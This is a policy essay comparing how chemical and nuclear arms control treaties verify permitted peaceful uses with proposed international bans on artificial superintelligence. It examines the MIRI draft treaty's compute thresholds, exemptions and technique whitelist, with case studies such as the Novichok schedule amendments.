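# Verifying permitted purposes under chemical and nuclear arms control, as a model for AI exemptions

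## Bans that allow peaceful uses, and the problem of exempting AI

Some arms control treaties restrict a technology that people also depend on for peaceful purposes. The two largest are the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states give up chemical weapons but keep their chemical industries, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT), under which most states give up nuclear weapons but may still run reactors. Under each treaty, inspectors from an international agency visit plants to check that the permitted work is what the state claims it to be. In the past few years, several groups have proposed a similar ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly every mental task. Their proposals would exempt some AI work, such as systems that drive cars or help doctors diagnose patients. Anyone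 enforcing such a ban would also have to check that exempted work is what it is claimed to be, and the record of chemical and nuclear inspectors is probably the best evidence available on how to do that.

### Why an exemption needs checking

Peaceful uses and weapons often require mostly the same materials and equipment. Manufacturers make plastics with phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb. A state that claims a permitted purpose (a use that a treaty allows for a technology it otherwise restricts) can therefore lawfully collect much of the equipment and expertise it would need for a prohibited weapon. The remaining step is diversion, which means moving material or equipment from the permitted use to the prohibited one. A state's breakout time is how long it needs to get from permitted activity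 to the prohibited result once it decides to, and it can be short.

If nobody checks how states use a peaceful-use exemption, a state can hide weapons work behind it. Honest states then have a reason to keep their own weapons options open, because they cannot tell from outside whether a rival's plant is doing what the rival claims.

Banning nuclear and chemical technology outright would remove the need to verify peaceful uses, but few governments would give up their power stations or drug industries. Governments join partly because the treaties promise peaceful use, and the preamble to the NPT affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties.

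In 1946, American planners proposed another approach in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan that followed it. States would have handed over fissionable raw materials and every dangerous nuclear activity to an international organisation, leaving inspectors far less to judge about the purposes of national programmes. The plan failed amid Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty and Soviet suspicion that Washington wanted to preserve its nuclear lead (Hatz 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). Later treaties left the technology under national control, which made inspection unavoidable.

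### The two treaties and their agencies

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, counts 193 states that have ratified it, one that has signed without ratifying, and three that have not signed. No party may develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and all parties had to destroy any they held.

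The Chemical Weapons Convention permits nearly all of chemistry. Under its general-purpose criterion, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Parties also commit to helping one another exchange chemicals, equipment and know-how for peaceful purposes as fully as possible.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. Each party sends it formal declarations of relevant sites, materials and activities, and inspectors then visit the declared sites. How strict the checks are depends largely on three lists of chemicals, called Schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have high weapons potential and little or no industrial use, and get the strictest checks. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, and these get the lightest checks. Any party may also request a challenge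 inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another party's territory.

The NPT entered into force in 1970. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and it has 191 parties. Unlike the Convention, it divides its parties into two classes. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) promise not to give nuclear weapons to others or help them build any. The other parties promise never to acquire them. They keep the right to use nuclear energy peacefully, and in return they accept inspection.

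The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, carries out the inspections. It is older than the treaty, as governments agreed on its Statute in 1956. Its safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty contains little on how safeguards should work, and each state settles the details in a separate agreement with the agency. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 surveillance cameras, about 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or moved equipment.

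### What an inspector has to establish

Safeguards specialists distinguish between the correctness of a declaration, meaning whether what the state declared is true, and its completeness, meaning whether the state declared everything it should have. An inspector verifying a permitted purpose therefore has to check whether the declared work is what the state says it is and whether there is undeclared work elsewhere.

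To check declared activity, an inspector goes to the named plant, measures what is there and compares it with the paperwork. An inspector looking for undeclared activity has no named site to start from. No measurement at a declared reactor can prove that a state has no secret one, so the best an agency can do is gather information from many sources and look for inconsistencies. The IAEA has a separate instrument for this, the Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and access.

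Inspectors can verify that states have destroyed the chemical weapons they declared without establishing that the declarations were complete. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying its stockpile, and the OPCW confirmed that the last of the world's declared chemical weapons were gone. According to NTI's chronology, the OPCW estimated in December 2024, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, that over 100 chemical weapons sites remained in Syria, a party to the Convention. A large question about Syria's declaration was still open.

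A violator can also choose between misusing a declared plant and building a hidden one. Strict checks at declared plants make diversion riskier and a hidden plant relatively more attractive, while a strong search for hidden plants has the opposite effect. A regime that is good at only one of these tasks mostly shifts violations to the other route.

### The MIRI draft and its carveouts

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology for AI, or the reverse. Critics of the comparison point out that a nuclear weapon is one narrow kind of device, while AI is a general-purpose technology used across the whole economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private actors do much of the development. This matters for exemptions because inspectors would face a great many claims of permitted purpose if nearly every use is peaceful, and would struggle to confirm that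 declarations are complete if the activity is hard to detect. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful where it breaks down, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI.

The fullest worked example is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's *Summary* says the opening article is modelled on the NPT. But the draft is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention in that no party, including the United States and China, may build what it bans. An international Coalition Technical Body would do the work that the OPCW and the IAEA do, under an Executive Council initially made up of those two countries.

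The drafters also require verification to achieve more than it has under the nuclear regime. The NPT has survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which left, acquired nuclear weapons. The drafters hold that a single superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere, would be a catastrophe, so a comparable record would be a failure.

Their main control is on training. To train an AI system, developers repeatedly run data through a neural network and adjust its internal parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. The drafters would have preferred to limit what a finished system can do, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict this before training, so they use compute as a proxy.

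| Training compute | Ordinary rule | With a carveout |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Not needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, listed techniques only | Presumption of approval |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Possible, under the technical body's oversight |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so parties could not lawfully repeat that run. A further limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the additional training a model receives after its first large run, and to any new training of models older than the treaty.

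To prevent hidden training, parties would move every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits. One H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations per second at the standard precision, so 16 perform about 1.6 × 10^16. The draft's own calculation, which uses lower precision at half of peak speed, gives the same number. At that rate, an unregistered cluster just under the limit would take about 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the ban at 10^24.

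Under the fourth paragraph of Article IV, the technical body may authorise exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General deems safe. Either member of the Executive Council can veto an exemption. An exempted AI system is a system or training run that a wider prohibition allows because its use is narrow or judged safe. Such a system could exceed 10^24 FLOP.

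This exemption for medical technology requires inspectors to make a different kind of judgment. The other limits in Article IV are mostly numerical. An inspector who knows which chips a run used and for how long can work out whether it exceeded 10^24, whatever its owner intended. Under the exemption, the inspector must also decide whether a system is medical technology, a term the article leaves undefined. The drafters chose compute to avoid judging what an AI system is for or what it might do, but the exemption requires that judgment for the largest runs.

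The written controls are also weakest for exempted training runs above 10^24 FLOP, where the text requires only oversight by the technical body. As worded, the duty to submit all training code and data, the sign-off by inspectors from both countries, and the list of approved techniques apply only to runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The drafters presumably intend something at least as strict for larger exempted runs, and they leave much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would write later, but the text does not require it. It is also unclear how an exemption would interact with the post-training limit, which matters because many developers build a medical system by further training a general one.

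Research has a separate exemption. Article VIII restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient chips, and training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. Application-specific research in fields such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling is still allowed, provided that it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The exemption therefore depends on what the research leads to as well as its stated aim, and a team may not know what its work will lead to when it starts.

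Suppose a carmaker declares a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a driving system. To verify correctness, inspectors would check whether the code, data and compute match the declaration, and then whether the finished model is useful only for driving. To verify completeness, they would check whether the carmaker or its government has other chips, or has run anything else on the declared ones. The draft provides a fair number of tools for verifying completeness, including a register of chip clusters that parties would update every 90 days. For correctness, it provides tools for examining the training run but far fewer for examining what the owner does with the model afterwards. The drafters think it is much easier to verify whether somebody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

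### Exemptions in other proposals

The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets the line a thousand times higher in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay published in 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Its chapter "How to not build AGI" proposes hard caps of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 FLOP per second on running a system. No purpose would be exempt from the caps, and only an international agreement could lift them. Below the caps, the strictest rules would apply to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their developers would be liable for any harm the systems cause, even without being at fault. The maker of a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would stay under the ordinary rules.

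Under the *Appendixes* to Aguirre's Keep the Future Human, a developer who wants lighter treatment writes a safety case, a structured argument that the system is weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, and an agency or an auditor it has credentialed approves it. A system is "narrow" if the developer specifically designed and trained it for a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks. A "passive" system must remain so "even under modest modification", which is a stricter test than any in the MIRI carveout because it concerns what the system could become. A developer who relies on a model's small size only has to supply credible estimates of its compute.

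The weak point is verification between states. Aguirre suggests that hardware oversight could consist of telemetry alone, with no access to the data or the models. That would reassure companies and let an international agency confirm how much computing took place. But national authorities would still judge the purpose of the computing, and a rival government would have to trust their judgment. The equivalent in chemistry would be an OPCW that received each plant's tonnage and let the host state vouch for how the chemicals were used.

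ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes national regulation that would require a licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would submit plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down. These plans concern how dangerous a system is, not whether it serves the use its developer named. Under ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, which aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, national regulators would let developers deploy a system only once they had made a valid safety case.

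The higher the compute threshold, the fewer training runs need an exemption. The carmaker's run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP needs one under the MIRI draft, but it falls below ControlAI's licensing threshold, and Aguirre would not even require it to be registered. A higher threshold spares inspectors many disputes about purpose, but it does so by also allowing general-purpose models of the same size.

ControlAI also drafted a British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. MLex (2026) reported on 7 September that Sobel would present it the next day. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, such bills very rarely become law. The purpose clause of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* commits Britain to preventing superintelligence, and the bill would also provide for monitoring and restricting its precursors. Such a ban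 might not need an exemption for a hospital's diagnostic model, which falls outside it unless an official decides that the model, or the training run behind it, is a precursor. To decide that, the official would have to find out what the model can do and what its owner wants it for.

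## Defining the ban by purpose instead of by list

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention defined a chemical weapon by what its holder intends to do with it, and kept lists only as a guide to what inspectors should check. Banning a list of known poisons would have outlawed chlorine, on which much of the chemical industry depends, and left any poison invented later legal. An exemption for medical or driving AI also depends on purpose, so its drafters could learn from how the negotiators made purpose something an inspector could test.

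### Article II, clause by clause

Article I of the Convention bans chemical weapons, and Article II defines them in three parts. Part (a) covers toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals that react to form them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Part (b) covers munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm by releasing those chemicals, and part (c) covers equipment specifically designed for use with them. Items covered by any one part count as chemical weapons on their own, so a state can't avoid the ban by storing the chemicals and the empty munitions separately.

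A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Its origin and the way somebody made it do not matter. The definition therefore begins with nearly everything poisonous, and the exception then takes most of it out again. Article II.9 lists the permitted purposes:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical "or other peaceful purposes"
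- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks
- military purposes that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare (some rocket fuels are very poisonous)
- law enforcement, including riot control, a purpose whose limits states still dispute

As the OPCW explains in *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the Convention does not define "chemical weapons purposes" and only lists the permitted ones. Anyone who holds a toxic chemical without a permitted purpose therefore has a chemical weapon, even if nobody can find a plan of attack.

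Inspectors cannot see intention, but part (a) also sets a condition they can check. The exception for chemicals intended for permitted purposes holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". An inspector can identify the chemical and measure how much there is. If the amount makes no sense for the declared use, the exception fails, whatever the owner says about motives.

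Suppose, for example, that a plant declares that it makes 10,000 tonnes a year of polycarbonate, a clear plastic, by reacting phosgene with bisphenol A. Each repeating unit of the plastic uses up one molecule of phosgene, so from the molecular weights the plant needs about 3,900 tonnes, plus some for waste, which a chemist can estimate. An inspector who finds records for 4,000 tonnes has little to ask about. If the records show 6,000 tonnes, the owner has to account for roughly 2,000 tonnes that the plastic does not explain. If the inspector finds the nerve agent sarin in the same plant, the type of chemical alone is inconsistent with the declared purpose, because making polycarbonate does not require sarin.

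The test can show that a stock falls outside the exception, but it cannot prove that the owner's intentions are peaceful. The plant with 4,000 tonnes still handles a war gas in bulk, and calculations based on last year's output cannot rule out a later change of plan.

Article II.8 extends the same reasoning to buildings. With some exceptions for small or incidental production, a plant counts as a chemical weapons production facility if, at any time since 1946, it made a chemical that could be used as a weapon and for which the state has no permitted use above one tonne a year. The lack of peaceful demand substitutes for evidence of the owner's intent.

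Perry Robinson (1998) explained in *The CWC Verification Regime* that the negotiators copied the general-purpose criterion from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He thought it had two functions. It covers agents that are still secret or undiscovered, so that the treaty keeps up with technology. It also protects ordinary industry, since a disarmament treaty without the criterion would have had to suppress chemicals such as chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide.

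### What the schedules are for

The ban also covers toxic chemicals that are not in the three schedules. According to a note in Article II's definition of a toxic chemical, the schedules identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures", meaning declarations and inspections. The guidelines that the OPCW (2019) reprints with the lists direct states considering a chemical for Schedule 1 to ask whether anyone has developed or used it as a weapon, and whether its structure closely resembles that of other dangerous chemicals. Each schedule lists toxic chemicals and precursors separately. Some entries name a single substance, while others describe a family of molecules.

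A listed chemical can therefore be lawful, and an unlisted one can be a weapon. Saxitoxin, a natural poison, is on Schedule 1, yet drug companies may use it in small amounts. Botulinum toxin is on no schedule, and a company may sell it as a medicine, but an army that loads it into a shell has made a chemical weapon.

National authorities, rather than the OPCW, mostly apply the criterion to what Perry Robinson called the "huge multitude of unscheduled chemicals". These are the government offices that handle each state's duties under the Convention. Article VI obliges every party to make sure that toxic chemicals on its territory serve only permitted purposes, but it sets out detailed procedures mainly for the scheduled ones. Perry Robinson saw the danger of relying on states, since Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme from United Nations inspectors and the Soviet Union had built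 production capacity for biological weapons inside its civilian drug industry. He still thought that closer links between national and international authorities were a better remedy than a smaller national role.

A chemist can compare a molecule with the family descriptions in the schedules, but Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, doubts that the officials who do most of the general oversight can. They tend to prefer plain lists of names. If even the schedules are hard for them to use, the general purpose criterion is presumably harder still, because it requires a judgment about purpose. In day-to-day work, officials probably use the lists to make many of the decisions that legally depend on the criterion.

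### Novichok

The clearest test of this arrangement came from the Novichoks, several families of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not raise them in the negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of poison. So when the Convention opened for signature in 1993, Schedule 1 included no Novichoks. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, later published structures in a book. The OPCW's scientific advisers looked into the subject in 2011, but Kelle reports that they had nothing they could verify.

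On 4 March 2018 an attacker poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. An OPCW team collected its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. At the end of June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained a Novichok nerve agent. She died in July.

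This was illegal without any amendment to the treaty. The substance was toxic and its user meant to kill with it, so under the criterion it was a chemical weapon even though no schedule listed it. But states lacked routine verification. No laboratory had to declare work on the agent under the Schedule 1 rules, and the OPCW's scientists advised adding reference data to the database that helps laboratories recognise such agents.

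On 16 October 2018 (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019), the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok to Schedule 1. They defined the families broadly so that a chemist could not escape the list by changing a side chain slightly. By Kelle's figures, the descriptions cover about 3 × 10^11 possible molecules, not counting those with ring-shaped side chains. Russia complained that some of these molecules might not be especially toxic. In late November it proposed five narrower groups, one of which was a class of nerve agents that the United States had researched.

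The OPCW's Executive Council backed the first proposal in January 2019 and rejected the Russian package in February, because members could not agree that one of the five groups met the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both proposals went to the annual conference of all parties. In September Russia submitted a modified proposal without the disputed group. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) includes this version as an annex. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the Salisbury attack. They were the first changes ever made to the schedules.

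From that date, the change required states to declare facilities that worked with the new chemicals and accept inspections of them. But Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish its institute at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia would not have to declare the buildings if they were gone before June 2020.

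The new list proved incomplete within months. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that was not on any schedule. The OPCW found that the agent's structure combined features of two of the new entries. In April, Costanzi and Koblentz had urged states to add another Novichok family that seems to fit this description. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however long and sophisticated it is. He would keep the schedules, but he recommends that states reaffirm the purpose criterion and make clear that it applies beyond wars between states.

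Navalny survived, and died in 2024. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, reported that five European governments concluded in February 2026 that epibatidine, a poison from a tropical frog, had killed him. Britain later sanctioned two Russian research staff over the toxin, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*. The schedules list only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, so epibatidine is another weapon that only the criterion covers. It also shows the limits of the test of types and quantities. Pharmacologists have studied epibatidine as a painkiller, and the amount that kills one person would not look unusual in a research laboratory. An inspector can show that 2,000 tonnes of phosgene have no peaceful explanation, but cannot show the same for a few milligrams of a research chemical.

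### The nuclear alternative

Nuclear inspectors do not have to judge intentions in this way, because they start from a short list of materials, mainly uranium and plutonium, and check whether each state still has what its records show. Under the IAEA's standard agreement with NPT members without nuclear weapons, the agency aims to detect in good time whether a significant quantity (roughly, the amount that might be enough for a bomb) has left peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because the agreement covers unknown purposes, the agency does not have to find out who wanted the plutonium or why if enough for a bomb is missing.

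Nuclear arms control can rely on a short list of materials because only a few can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The formal definition omits neptunium, which could probably be used in a weapon, so the IAEA monitors it under separate arrangements. Chemists, however, can keep making new poisons, so a treaty on poisons needs a rule that also covers those nobody has thought of yet.

AI resembles both the chemical and the nuclear case. Researchers keep finding new training methods, so a list of dangerous methods would soon be out of date. But large-scale training needs specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the full text of the MIRI draft and its drafters' commentary, compares its monitoring of chips to IAEA safeguards.

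### Presuming the worst above a limit

Article I of the draft bans the development of superintelligence "by any means". Article II defines superintelligence as AI whose cognitive performance is so far above human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not apply this definition to a half-trained model and would not want to wait for a finished one, so Article II.2(a) adds a presumption. AI development that breaks the limits in Article IV without the technical body's explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

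This works much like the clause on types and quantities, except that the drafters fix the suspicious quantity beforehand. If the carmaker with a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a driving system goes ahead without authorisation, the draft treats the run as an attempt at superintelligence. The carmaker almost certainly has no such aim, but nobody has to prove a motive, and the definition offers no way to rebut the presumption. Scher and colleagues defend numerical limits partly by arguing that they prevent disputes over wording. They cite as precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

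A deeper reason the drafters could not simply adopt the criterion is that, in their view, a developer who honestly intends to build a helpful research assistant might end up with a superintelligence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a chemical's purpose decides whether it is a weapon, and nobody who honestly intends to make plastic ends up with a weapon by mistake. The drafters point out that the international ban on blinding laser weapons, which covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind, does not address accidental creation. A ban on superintelligence has to cover well-meaning developers too, so purpose alone cannot be the test. Someone who thinks superintelligence could only come from deliberate effort would find a purpose-based ban much more attractive.

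The comparison is less favourable to the draft for exempted systems. The presumption covers only unauthorised work, so it no longer applies once the technical body authorises the carmaker's run. A chemical loses its exemption as soon as its holder intends a prohibited use or keeps more than the permitted use can explain, but Article IV of the draft has no similar clause for exempted models. If the carmaker later sold its driving model as a general planning system, Article I would still forbid work towards superintelligence, and the technical body could presumably withdraw its approval. But neither remedy would require a check that the model still fits the purpose for which it was exempted. Negotiators could close this gap fairly easily by making each exemption valid only while the system and its use remain consistent with the declared purpose.

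### A list of what is allowed

The draft's AI Technique Whitelist works in the opposite way from the schedules. The schedules list dangerous chemicals, and a chemical missing from them escapes the strictest checks. The whitelist names approved training methods, and any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only those. An equivalent chemical rule would let a factory make only substances that the OPCW had already approved. A new training method could not escape the rules as the Novichoks escaped the schedules, because using an unapproved method in a large run would itself be a violation.

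The drawback is that useful methods must also wait for approval, and either the United States or China can veto a change. The schedules, by comparison, put no burden on a legitimate chemist's use of a chemical until someone adds it to them.

The whitelist has its own gap, since it does not apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP. How serious this is depends on the pace of research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match today's runs of 10^24 after a little over four years. The drafters rely on restrictions on research to prevent this. They also let the Director-General lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, which is much faster than the schedules allow. The lower thresholds last thirty days unless the Executive Council agrees to extend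 them.

However, the whitelist is of little use for judging exemptions. An inspector who finds sarin can infer a good deal about its owner's plans, because sarin has almost no peaceful use. But an approved method for training neural networks may work equally well for a cancer detector and a general chatbot, so an inspector who confirms that a hospital's model used only whitelisted techniques learns almost nothing about what the model is for.

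### Types and quantities for a model

The most promising idea to borrow is probably that an activity must be consistent with its declared purpose. The draft includes a duty to submit code, data and an estimate of total computation, which negotiators could extend to exempted runs. Inspectors could then compare these submissions with the declared purpose.

The training data is the closest equivalent to a "type". A driving system should have learned mainly from camera footage, sensor readings and records of human driving. If half of its data were computer code and mathematics papers, the developer would have to explain why. This check would catch crude deception. But a diagnostic system that reads doctors' notes has to understand language, and for that reason developers often start from a general language model. Wide-ranging text would then be consistent both with the medical purpose and with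 building a general system in disguise.

The obvious "quantity" for an AI model is its size. Chemistry fixes how much phosgene goes into a tonne of plastic, and any more adds nothing to the output, but no formula gives the amount of computation that a driving system needs. A larger model will often make slightly fewer mistakes, and a carmaker can argue that every avoided mistake saves lives. Inspectors could ask for results from smaller training runs to see how much the last tenfold increase in computation improved driving. That would expose a developer whose extra computation made no difference to driving, but it would not settle what to do about one whose extra computation helped a little and also made the model more capable in general.

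The comparison works better once a model is in use. Suppose a hospital network declares a model that uses 10^15 operations to read a scan and reads two million scans a year. Sixteen H100 chips running at full speed would finish those 2 × 10^21 operations in about a day and a half. Real systems run well below full speed and need spare capacity at busy times, but a network that kept 1,000 H100s for this work would have as much to explain as the plant with 6,000 tonnes of phosgene.

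An inspector could also check a model's tools, much as the Convention treats munitions and equipment separately. Tools are the things a model can operate, such as a web browser, a program that runs code or a laboratory robot. A model that reads scans needs the hospital's image archive but has no evident use for a program that runs arbitrary code. An inspector can easily compare the list of tools with the model's purpose. But an owner can connect a new tool in an afternoon, whereas converting a chemical plant takes time and construction work, so the tools would need continuous monitoring.

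The phrase doesn't help when the prohibited act needs only a small quantity. An exempted model is a file, and one copy is enough to use it for something else, which may barely change the declared workload of the chips it runs on. The inspector is then in much the same position as with the frog poison, because the holding is consistent with a permitted purpose and also enough for a prohibited one.

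## Quantity limits and graded declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets quantity thresholds because no agency could track every few milligrams of poison in the world's laboratories. If a site handles more than a certain amount of a chemical, its government must declare the site, and above a second, usually higher threshold, OPCW inspectors may visit. The thresholds are lowest for chemicals that are useful to armies but to hardly anyone else.

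### The thresholds

The amounts are in Parts VI to IX of the Convention's Verification Annex. Part VI covers the weapon agents (*Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Parts VII and VIII are the *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and the *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. Part IX, the *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals in bulk.

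| Chemicals | Example | Declaration above (per year) | Inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, at a state's single small-scale facility | Sarin | Any production | Any production |
| Schedule 1, at one other facility for protective work (maximum 10 kg) | Sarin | Any production | Any production |
| Schedule 1, at other research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities (maximum 10 kg each) | Nitrogen mustard | 100 g | 100 g |
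| Schedule 2, part A, starred | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | Amiton, a pesticide related to VX | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes at one plant | 200 tonnes at one plant |
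| Other unlisted organic chemicals | Solvents, plastics ingredients | 200 tonnes at one site | 200 tonnes at one site |

Compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine have a lower threshold because the classic chemical weapons agents contain these elements. Sarin has phosphorus and fluorine, VX has phosphorus and sulfur, and mustard gas has sulfur. A pesticide plant that handles such compounds probably has much of the equipment and skill that a nerve agent plant would need, even if everything it makes is lawful.

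The UK government's guide to the declaration form, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), explains that the inspection threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals is ten times the declaration threshold. Sites between the two thresholds are declared to the OPCW but get no routine inspections. A plant has to count any Schedule 2 chemical that it produces, processes or consumes towards the threshold, but it counts Schedule 3 chemicals only if it produces them. A factory that buys 5,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and uses all of it therefore does not have to make a site declaration.

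Governments also report less detail as the risk falls. For Schedule 1 they give exact quantities, production methods and the recipient of every shipment. For Schedule 2 they give yearly totals for each site and the type of product or customer. For Schedule 3 they give only a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and a purpose. In the previous section's example, the government would declare the same range whether the polycarbonate plant made 4,000 tonnes of phosgene or 6,000. Somebody would have to check the plant's own records to find the suspicious 2,000 tonnes.

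A company could try to stay below the thresholds by spreading production over several sites. To make this harder, each state reports national totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, with imports and exports broken down by country, so that one state's exports can be checked against another's imports. Britain collects these figures for any amount, however small. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), 253 British organisations contributed to the totals in 2025, but only nine made a full Schedule 2 declaration and none made a full Schedule 3 declaration.

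Most declared sites are in the lowest-risk category. In the 2023 figures from India's national authority, the NACWC, 602 of 680 declarations were for other chemical production facilities and two were for Schedule 1.

### Exempting the weapon agents themselves

Schedule 1 is the closest precedent for exempting an AI system that a ban would otherwise prohibit, because its exemption covers the substances the treaty aims to abolish. Armies need small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks and detectors, and doctors have used nitrogen mustard to treat cancer since the 1940s.

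Part VI permits Schedule 1 chemicals for four purposes: research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective. It omits industry, agriculture and law enforcement, which are permitted purposes for toxic chemicals in general. The limit on quantity is also stricter. Amounts of ordinary toxic chemicals have to be "consistent with" a permitted purpose, but amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals must be "strictly limited to those which can be justified", so the holder has to show why the amount is needed.

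However good its justification, a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for these purposes, and may acquire no more than one tonne a year. The yearly limit stops a state from using up a tonne and making another in the same year. One tonne is tiny next to the nearly 28,000 tonnes that the United States once declared, though a terrorist would need far less than a tonne.

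Each state that makes these chemicals must normally do so at a single small-scale facility. Production there must run in separate batches, in vessels of at most 100 litres, and the total volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. If a fifth of that volume came out as finished agent, the facility would need about ten full rounds of production to make a tonne. These limits are easy to enforce because an inspector can measure a vessel even when it is not in use. They also lengthen breakout time, since a government that wanted an arsenal would first have to build a larger plant.

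The Convention allows three exceptions to the single facility:

- One other facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes.
- Any number of facilities may make between 100 g and 10 kg a year each for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, within the national tonne.
- Laboratories may make less than 100 g a year each for those same civilian purposes, with no declaration to the OPCW and no inspection.

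Protective work gets no such small-laboratory exception, presumably because testing defences against nerve agents is the permitted activity that looks most like developing them.

The 100 g exception is generous. About 10 milligrams of VX on the skin can kill an adult, so 100 g is nominally 10,000 lethal doses. The negotiators were mostly worried about stocks large enough for war, and left smaller amounts to national governments. In Britain, producing, possessing or using Schedule 1 chemicals generally requires a licence. Eleven organisations held one for medical, pharmaceutical or research work in 2025, and two of them could produce the chemicals. But only one organisation in the country filed a Schedule 1 declaration for the OPCW.

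### Paperwork before and after

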